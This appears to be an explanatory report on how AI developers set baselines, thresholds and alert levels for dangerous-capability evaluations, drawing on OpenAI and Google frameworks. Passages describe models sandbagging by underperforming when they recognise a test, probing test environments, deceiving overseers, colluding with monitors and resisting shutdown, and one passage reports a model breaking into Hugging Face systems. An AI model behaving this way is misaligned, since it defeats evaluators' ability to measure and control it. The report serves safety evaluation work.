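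METR leaves the limits blank but supplies reference scores to help developers set them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. GPT-4o's score comes from asking the model each question 32 times and taking its most common answer. A developer that gives its own model only one attempt per question would make that model look weaker by comparison.

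A baseline with a fixed date becomes outdated without harm, because by late 2026 most serious new models will exceed the best of early 2024 and their developers will have to do the fuller tests. A moving baseline is riskier. Reflection AI rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models. Beam received that rating for biological weapons, although it scored 31 points above the experts on VCT-V2 and scored highest of all 13 models on the pathogen test.

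This makes some sense, because a malicious user could download GLM-5.2 instead, so withholding Beam would achieve little. But the next developer can make the same argument by pointing to Beam. McCaslin and colleagues call this "ratcheting", where each new model looks ordinary beside the last while the absolute level of ability becomes worrying. A company that compares its models with recent ones should therefore also keep a fixed baseline, such as the experts' scores.

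### Telling progress from chance

A company that compares two models needs to know how much of the difference could be luck. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 200 cuts the standard error of a 47% score from about 5 points to 3.5. For the earlier model's 38%, the standard error is 3.4 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.4²), or 4.9 points, and the 95% margin would be 1.96 times that, about 9.6 points. The rise from 38% to 47% is 9 points, so it could be due to chance.

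This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them. If *r* is the correlation between their results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points and the margin of error to 6.8, so chance would no longer easily explain a 9-point difference.

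If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, both models solve about 60 tasks and both fail about 90. The newer model alone solves 34, and the older one alone solves 16. Only these 50 tasks help to show which model is better, and a split of 34 to 16 is unlikely to be luck. With no correlation, the newer model alone would solve about 58 tasks and the older one alone about 40. The newer model would still lead by 18 tasks, but that lead is much less convincing when 98 tasks are solved by only one model.

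| Comparison | Rise (points) | 95% margin, unrelated runs | 95% margin, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% to 38% | 7 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| 38% to 47% | 9 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| 31% to 47% | 16 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

The rise over six months is clear on either calculation. The company needs the paired comparison to assess the three-month steps, which requires having kept each model's result on every task. It should also calculate the correlation from those results instead of assuming 0.5.

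Both methods assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks use 40 simulated networks, with five tasks in each, and a model that gets into a network solves all five. The test is then only as precise as one with 40 independent tasks, and the standard error at a score of 47% rises to 7.9 points. Running the test again doesn't solve this, because the tasks stay the same. Reflection AI ran each model three times on its automated benchmarks. The five best models on the pathogen test still scored within one point of each other, which is far too close to rank them with only 100 questions.

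### Reference systems as the baseline

A result can be compared with the score of a known system, called a reference system, on the same test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, uses a reference system in AILuminate. This benchmark measures how often a chatbot responds unsafely to prompts about crime, weapons, self-harm and other hazards, so a lower percentage is better.

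MLCommons began its AI Safety Benchmark with a trial version in 2024, which was in effect a public measurement period. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) warned readers not to use this version to assess the safety of AI systems and withheld the names of the 13 models they tested.

For every grade except the best, the group divided each model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference model. If the reference responds unsafely 20% of the time and another model 25%, the other model is 1.25 times as unsafe. The best grade required a rate of 0.1% or less. The group also considered two other methods. Fixed limits, such as 25% unsafe responses for "high risk", are easy to understand, but nobody had good evidence for where to set them. Ranking models against each other would penalise a safe model if the others were even safer.

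The trial's grades were fragile. Human annotators checked a sample of responses that the automatic grader had flagged as unsafe, and agreed with the grader on only 54% of them. The reference rates were also very low. The reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the 2,290 prompts on indiscriminate weapons, or about seven, so a few mistakes by the grader could change another model's grade.

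*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, in which MLCommons replaced the single grader with a group of specialised models. In the trial, the candidates for the reference were open models that did well on general tasks. For version 1.0, MLCommons instead takes the two systems that score best on AILuminate itself, among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the baseline. The new grades are also stricter at the bottom of the scale.

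| Trial version (2024) | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Low risk: 0.1% unsafe or less | Excellent: 0.1% unsafe or less |
| Moderate-low: at most half the reference rate | Very Good: at most half the reference rate |
| Moderate: similar to the reference | Good: between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Moderate-high: 2 to 4 times the reference rate | Fair: from 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
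| High: more than 4 times the reference rate | Poor: 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons now publishes grades for named systems, and Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release or buy one. The new grader tends to call safe responses unsafe. The reference score has the same bias, so much of the error cancels in the ratio, but a system's margin of error can still cover several grades. For a newer test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), MLCommons again started with a draft version and unnamed models, and warned that the grader's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

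Grades based on a reference go out of date when the reference changes. Suppose the reference responds unsafely 2% of the time and a chatbot does so 2.5% of the time. The chatbot's rate is 1.25 times the reference rate, which earns a Good. If small open models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, the same chatbot drops to Fair even though its responses haven't changed. Ghosh and colleagues want this to happen because it raises expectations as the technology improves. But grades from different years are then comparable only if the raw percentages are also available.

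In a dangerous-capability evaluation, updating the reference would have the opposite effect. As the reference became better at cyber-attacks, each new model would look less alarming beside it. The invented company should therefore freeze its reference, for example by keeping a copy of one downloadable model with its prompts and tools. Running that model regularly also helps the company check the test. If the unchanged model's score moves from 20% to 28%, and the difference is too large to be chance, the test must have changed. After a few years the frozen model will be too weak to be much use as a comparison for new models, but the company can still use it for this check.

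### When the baseline is too low

A baseline is misleading if the comparison group didn't perform at its best. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a new model looks more dangerous than it is when the experts it is compared with make little effort. Weak elicitation of an earlier model makes the next model's progress look larger than it is, and means the company has released a more capable model than it realised.

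Suppose the newer model scored 47% and the older one 38%, but the engineers gave the newer model better hacking tools. When they rerun the older model with those tools, it scores 45%. So 7 of the 9 points of apparent progress came from the tools, and the older model, which has been on sale for three months, is only 2 points behind its successor.

Small technical faults can lower scores as well. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer instructions, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected this for all models. Refusals can also lower scores. On a test of advanced biology, Beam scored 37.9% overall but 39.8% on the questions it did not refuse.

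*Sandbagging* means scoring below true ability on purpose. A developer can arrange it by testing its model carelessly, and a model could do it unprompted if it recognised a test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. False scores from a measurement period would stay in the baseline, so progress would look slow and the company would expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they did. A narrow margin of error does not rule out sandbagging, because a model can underperform consistently.

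The remedies for weak elicitation and sandbagging overlap. In its template, METR tells developers to try several ways of running a model as an agent, train it to use tools, and read transcripts for simple failures. To show that a model can't do a task, the developer may also have to fine-tune it (train it further) so that it attempts even harmful tasks. Fine-tuning on similar tasks with worked solutions might also bring out an ability the model was hiding. But fine-tuning can also teach the model new skills, so the company should record the tuned score separately and never compare it with an untuned baseline.

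METR also recommends measuring how scores change with the effort put into elicitation. If a model scores 38% after one day of work, 44% after a week and 49% after a month, its true ability is probably higher than 49%, and evaluators should note this when they report the baseline. If the scores level off, the final score is more likely to be close to the model's true ability, though a sandbagging model could produce the same pattern.

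Removing a model's safeguards before testing doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without them, possibly because the training that removed refusals had damaged other abilities. A company should test both versions and use the higher score.

Some signs point more specifically to sandbagging. A model deserves closer examination if it writes excellent software but fails easy hacking tasks, or if it solves hard tasks but fails simple ones of the same kind. The explanation may be innocent, for example that the developer removed hazardous material from the training data. Transcripts can help determine the cause. Reflection AI searched the records of a DNA-design task for signs that models were reasoning about how it would grade them or inspecting the test environment.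 Such a search would miss a model that does not write down its reasons.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three 2025 reports described its elicitation in full. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a company's earlier models were weak or whether it had tested them badly.

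## Turning baseline data into a threshold

A baseline score shows how a model compares with people or other models, but not at what level the model becomes dangerous. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human-written solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google still placed the model below its alert threshold. RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model can beat the human solutions and still be unable to replace a research team.

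A model can also become dangerous before it reaches expert level. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) points out that a model weaker than people could still enable unprecedented attacks through automation. A human expert can attack only a few hospitals at a time, but a criminal could run a thousand copies of a mediocre model to attack many at once. A payment scheme for hospitals can set its threshold at the median hospital because it compares hospitals with each other, but the median security expert's performance does not mark the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

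The experts' average of 62% on the invented cyber benchmark is therefore only a candidate threshold. Developers have no agreed way to check it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), how test performance translates into risk is still an open question.

### Asking experts about each task

Exam boards face a similar problem when they choose a pass mark. Many use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Each panellist's estimates add up to the score they expect the candidate to get, and the average of these totals across the panel becomes the pass mark.

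For the cyber benchmark, the borderline case is a model just good enough to let a small criminal group with no expert disable a hospital's network. One panellist gives this model a 0.9 probability of solving each of the 80 easiest tasks, 0.6 for each of the 70 tasks of medium difficulty and 0.2 for each of the 50 hardest. The expected score is 72 + 42 + 10 = 124 out of 200 tasks, or 62%. The other four panellists' estimates are 54%, 58%, 66% and 70%, so the panel's average is also 62%.

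In this example the panel happens to agree with the experts' average, but another risk model could give a different number. If the criminal group included a good programmer, a weaker AI model would be enough and the threshold would be lower. With five panellists who disagree this much, the panel's figure also has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Unlike examiners, who have taught many borderline students, the panellists have never seen a borderline dangerous model.

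Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, reversed the question and asked how dangerous a model with a given ability would be. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges that records how long the fastest human team needed for each, and picked five challenges with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if it had access to a model that could solve that challenge but none harder. Without a model, forecasters had put this probability at 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% for the models of the time and at 40–65% for a model that had mastered the benchmark. A company could plot such estimates against benchmark scores, choose the highest probability it will accept, and use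 the matching score as its threshold.

The numbers are weak because they come from only five people. Seven experts had answered every question, but two had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about whether such puzzles resemble real malware work. For a challenge that took the fastest team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while an expert in the other group started at 35%. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the challenges came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real harm.

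*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, in which a language model plays a series of experts and researchers average its estimates. The estimated risk rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, as it should. This is a useful check on the order of the estimates, but they could all still be too low.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Controlled trials with people, also called human-uplift trials, directly measure how much a model helps. Like UK AISI, the Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic trials to calibrate thresholds on simpler tests.

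Trials need many participants. Suppose 40 teams of novices try to take over a simulated hospital network with the help of the 47% model, and 40 teams try without it. Five teams succeed with the model and two without, so the success rates are 12.5% and 5%. The difference is 7.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the company can't tell from this trial whether the model helped. It would need about 220 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

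A trial can also test only existing models. If no model scores above 47%, the company has to extrapolate to 62%, and the Forum warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may be a meaningful step towards danger. Trials also lag behind releases, as Anthropic found. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses preliminary results from a laboratory trial of novices in a biological threat scenario, but those novices had used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other earlier models.

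Realistic exercises without human participants are faster. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard cyber challenges that each cover a single step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then ran 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack in several stages, and the model finished none. The older test alone would have made Gemini 3 Pro look close to the critical level.

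The newer result is reassuring, but 13 challenges is a small sample. A model that could complete a fifth of all such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Even with a panel and a trial, the company will be unsure whether a particular model is dangerous. It needs to decide how probable the danger must be before it acts. It can work this out by comparing the harm of acting when the model is safe with the harm of failing to act when it is dangerous.

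Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it wastes C_F whenever the model was harmless, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_F. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or about 5%. The company should then hold back a model even if it is very probably harmless, and about 19 out of 20 alarms at this cut-off will be false.

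The company can use the same rule to set its margin for error. The standard error of a score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, as calculated for the baseline. On a bell curve, about 5% of values lie more than 1.65 standard errors above the average. A model that scores 1.65 × 3.5, or 5.8 points, below the threshold therefore has roughly a 5% chance of having a true score at or above it. With a threshold of 62%, the company should act at 56.2%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off probability falls to 1% and the margin grows to 8.2 points. These margins treat 62% as exact. Including the panel's uncertainty would widen the 5.8-point margin to 7.4 points.

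C_M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If the planned safeguards would stop half of the attacks, the cost ratio drops from 20 to 10 and the cut-off rises to 9%. C_F also depends on the action. An extra week of red-teaming might cost a tenth as much as a delayed release, in which case a probability of 0.5% would justify the extra week. The Forum gives the same reason for preferring to test too many models in depth rather than too few.

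It is hard to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A miss might be 20 times as bad or 2,000 times, depending partly on whether slight help to many novices is more worrying than decisive help to one attacker, which the Forum leaves open. Writing the ratio down at least lets others dispute it. A company that acts only when danger seems more likely than not is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm, whether or not it intends to.

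### Setting an alert threshold

Even if today's model is safely below the threshold, its successor may exceed it before anyone runs the test again. An alert threshold is a lower level that leaves time to prepare. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two levels a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

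The simplest formula for such a buffer is

alert threshold = threshold − (monthly growth × months between tests) − error margin

The invented company's models gained 16 points in six months, or roughly 3 points a month. If the company tests every three months, the alert threshold is 62 − 9 − 5.8, or about 47%. If it tests every six months, the threshold is 62 − 18 − 5.8, or about 38%. The newest model, at 47%, has just about reached the three-month threshold. The previous model, at 38%, would already have just about reached the six-month threshold.

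| Growth per month | Alert if tested monthly | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 points | 53% | 47% | 38% |
| 4 points | 52% | 44% | 32% |
| 6 points | 50% | 38% | 20% |

The growth rate matters most when tests are far apart. Doubling it from 3 to 6 points a month lowers the monthly alert by 3 points but the six-monthly one by 18. The company doesn't know its growth rate precisely. Even with the paired comparison, the margin on the 16-point gain was 6.7 points, so the true rate could be from 1.6 to 3.8 points a month. For six-monthly tests, that range puts the alert between 47% and 33%. The company should use the faster rate, because if it plans for average growth, actual growth will exceed the plan in many intervals.

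Past growth may also be a poor guide to future growth. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, two weeks after making Gemini 4 Argon widely available. Carbon scored 71% on CWE-bench, a security benchmark, and Argon scored 68%. Three points in two weeks is twice the rate in the invented example, although launch dates don't show how long each model spent in development. If faster progress makes the buffer seem inadequate, Google's framework lets the company test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

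The 5.8-point margin covers only sampling error, and weak elicitation can lower a score by far more. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. No practical margin could cover an error that large, so the company has to improve its elicitation before it relies on the formula.

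### Whether the warning comes early enough

An alert threshold works only if weaker abilities show up in tests some time before the dangerous ones. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), the weaker ability must be a prerequisite for the dangerous one, testers must be able to draw out the weaker ability, and the gap between the two must be longer than the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't currently justify these assumptions rigorously, and that regulators should make them publish and defend the assumptions anyway.

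The warning can fail if the gap is shorter than expected and a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests. More frequent testing helps with this, but not if both abilities appear together, for example because a new training method improves them at the same time. Google also tests whenever it detects a large jump in capability, which would reveal such a change, but only after it had happened.

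How much a failed warning matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, a thorough test before release can still catch a sudden jump in capability, provided nobody steals the model first. But a model that might cause harm by itself could do so during training or internal use, before any release decision.

Google's cyber results are one case in which the warning came early, by several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) all reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quoted Google's safety report on that model, in which the company said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level. This is encouraging for cyber skills, which seem to have risen gradually, but it doesn't show that other abilities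 will do the same.

### Moving an alert after a model reaches it

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

There are good reasons to let a company raise its alert threshold later. It sets the first one with little data and may set it far too low. If it can't correct the mistake, every later model will trigger the alert, staff will learn to ignore it, and they will no longer be able to use it to see when the real danger is getting close. Suppose the invented company runs a large trial and finds that even a model scoring 65% gives novices no measurable help. Keeping the threshold at 47% would then cost money without making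 anyone safer.

The danger is that the company raises the alert threshold each time a model reaches it. Managers with a release waiting will look hard for reasons the threshold was too low, and nobody has a similar motive to argue that it was too high. Each revision may seem sensible, but together they can prevent the alert from ever having any consequence.

Google's treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks shows how hard it is to tell whether a revision corrects a threshold or weakens it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for these risks, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Google then revised its framework to calibrate it better to real-world harm. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier models on some biology tests and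 no differently on the virology test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the threshold either. Eight months later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level for biological information. The revision probably did little harm, because Google had kept safeguards in place for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that had removed its safeguards when its models tested below the alert threshold would have had less time to restore them.

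Some simple rules would make such revisions more trustworthy. The company could apply a new alert threshold only to later models, so that the model that triggered the alert still goes through the full response. It could also require evidence from a test it chose before seeing the alarming score. Google's 13 newer cyber challenges partly meet this standard, because Google developed them expecting the older set to become too easy. But a score of zero is weak evidence that a model is far from the critical level, because the model may be one small improvement away from its first success. The company should therefore also report how many stages of each attack the model completed.

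### Linking a new test to an old one

When a company replaces a test, it also loses the threshold, because 62% on the old test may correspond to 30% or 90% on the new one. It can convert the threshold by running the same models on both tests. The usual method comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b:

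P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number *a* describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

For a rough conversion, the company can treat each test as a single task, with *a* equal to 1 and the old test's difficulty set to 0. A score P on the old test then corresponds to an ability of ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose the three models that scored 31%, 38% and 47% on the old test score 12%, 16% and 22% on a harder one. These results fit the formula if the new test has a difficulty of about 1.17.

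| | Old test | Ability | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 31% | −0.80 | 12% |
| Middle model | 38% | −0.49 | 16% |
| Newest model | 47% | −0.12 | 22% |
| Threshold | 62% | 0.49 | 34% (calculated) |

A model exactly at the threshold would score 1 / (1 + e^(1.17 − 0.49)), or about 34%, on the new test. This figure is uncertain because there are only three shared models and 100 new tasks, and its 95% range runs from about 26% to 42% even if the errors in the scores are independent. Adding older public models would narrow this range. The conversion also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which would be doubtful if the old test covered single skills and the new one covered complete attacks.

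*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, applies this idea of a common scale to a wide range of existing benchmarks. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, sometimes years apart. On Epoch's scale, estimated capabilities have risen in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates or computing power. Such steady growth would make the growth term in an alert formula easier to estimate. But a scale built from many different benchmarks mostly reflects general ability, and it could miss a jump confined to hacking or virology.

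### What saturation does to a threshold

A test saturates when scores come so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Under the item-response formula, a gain of 1.1 units of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 75%, but the same gain raises a stronger model's score only from 97% to 99%. On the 200-task benchmark, that 2-point gain is four tasks, and a few faulty tasks could hide it.

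A threshold near the top of the scale may never trigger, because errors in the benchmark can keep scores below it. If 10 of the 200 tasks have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every task correctly scores only 95%, and a threshold of 96% would let it through. A lower threshold becomes less useful once all new models exceed it. It can still clear a weak model, but it can't show whether a strong one is slightly or far above the threshold. The company then has to treat every new model as dangerous or find other evidence.

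Saturation also makes it harder to link the test to its successor. The formula gives no definite ability for a score of 0% or 100%, so a model that solves everything on the old test or nothing on the new one can't be used to connect them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of Google's 12 older challenges and none of the 13 newer ones. A company needs several models with middling scores on the old test and at least some successes on the new one, so it has to introduce the new test before the old one saturates. If the invented company's models keep gaining 3 points a month, they will reach 80% in 11 months, and the replacement's own measurement period should be over by then.

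## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind separate tracked from binding capabilities

A capability threshold affects deployment only if the company has decided that the capability can hold back a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make that decision for whole categories of capability, such as cyber-attack skill, and choose individual tests later. Both companies also study other categories under weaker rules. Some of these already influence releases, although neither company has formally moved them under the stricter rules.

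### OpenAI's Tracked Categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. OpenAI measures these capabilities before each deployment the framework covers, and they are binding because each category has two thresholds that trigger safeguard requirements. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new, unprecedented route to severe harm, so safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not determined what safeguards would be enough at the Critical threshold, and the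 framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

A category becomes Tracked if the risk meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
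| Net new | Nobody could cause this harm, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it |

Voice-cloning fraud, for example, is plausible and measurable, but it would fail the third criterion unless the losses were enormous. The date in the fourth criterion sets a fixed baseline, which guards against ratcheting.

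The second criterion matters most for new tests, because a severe danger that OpenAI can't measure stays off the binding list. This is partly reasonable, since a binding limit can't be applied without a test. But it also means that the less OpenAI knows about a capability, the less that capability affects deployment decisions. The start-up Magic made the opposite choice when it promised to halt development if it lacked adequate tests.

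### The five Research Categories

OpenAI puts an ability in a Research Category if the company needs more research before it can measure the ability rigorously, or if the ability causes no severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. For each category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, improve the measurements and publish summaries where feasible. It periodically reviews the findings and sends the reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on deployments. The group judges whether the evidence justifies recommending a change to company practice or to the framework.

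| Research Category | The ability | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyber-attack, without human direction | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Behaving so differently in tests that the results mislead | Find elicitation that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
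| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging protections | If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that withstand this |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

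Only the entry for autonomous replication mentions promotion. The others describe what OpenAI would do while the category keeps its current status, and several of these responses could delay a release. Suppose the invented company finds that its model, which scored 47% on the cyber benchmark, was sandbagging and that its true score could be as high as 65%. OpenAI's rule would require the company to use a cautious upper bound such as 65%, which is above the 62% threshold. The sandbagging finding would then trigger cyber safeguards, even though sandbagging has no threshold of its own.

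The responses for autonomy and for undermining safeguards apply only if a model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category. A model could be very good at deceiving its overseers and trigger neither response if it was below High in all three Tracked Categories. None of OpenAI's models had reached High when it wrote the framework. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology, so they routinely met this condition, and the indirect effects of these two capabilities should have become routine too.

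Critics doubted from the start that these effects would be large. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company and called the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

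### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of an indirect effect came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place before deployment (Fortune, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

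The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards for a model with High cyber skill, and it includes, without further condition, protection against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The neighbouring column describes the risk that such a model could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

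On OpenAI's reading, whether a binding safeguard applied depended on long-range autonomy, a Research Category that is still under study. Such a category can therefore loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. The framework gives no threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders had nothing to check the company's judgement against. OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cyber skill and autonomy differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber skill because it couldn't rule it out, but it set the safeguards aside because it believed the model lacked autonomy.

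### What OpenAI moved in 2025

The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy (OpenAI, 2023), which the 2025 revision split into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category because OpenAI saw a distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in AI research that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. OpenAI also had separate tests for self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. OpenAI explained that the threat models for these two were not mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, but that both could qualify later.

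OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological capabilities to a Research Category. The expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. An attacker would also face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI did not argue that the harm would be small or say which criterion these capabilities failed, but the demotion seems to follow largely from the measurability criterion.

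OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

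The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but thought OpenAI still had its own responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to assess the decision, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. The model's answer is weak evidence, but the proposal is sensible because a Research Category imposes little burden and keeps the Safety Advisory Group supplied with reviews. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but the framework no longer requires anyone to report the findings to that group.

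### Whether OpenAI has promoted anything since

OpenAI appears to have promoted none of the five Research Categories, and the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest version of the framework almost 20 months after publication. But much of what the Research Categories cover has gained influence in other ways.

Legal requirements are one way a tracked capability can become binding. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes autonomy, deception and evading oversight, which OpenAI's older framework leaves to research. The new framework also defines severe harm much more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Harmful manipulation and loss of control can therefore now block a deployment.

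This gate is still vague for the newer risks. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers, except those for self-improvement, exploratory and says they may change substantially. The highest describes a model so stealthy that OpenAI could not reliably detect it evading human control, even by monitoring its written reasoning. For manipulation, OpenAI prefers to watch for misuse after deployment, so a test score is unlikely to hold back a model's release. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the company has two lists of risks and two definitions of severe harm.

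The second route is a rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company announced it on 18 August 2026, after one of its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and early tests of Astra suggested that it had critical cyber skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

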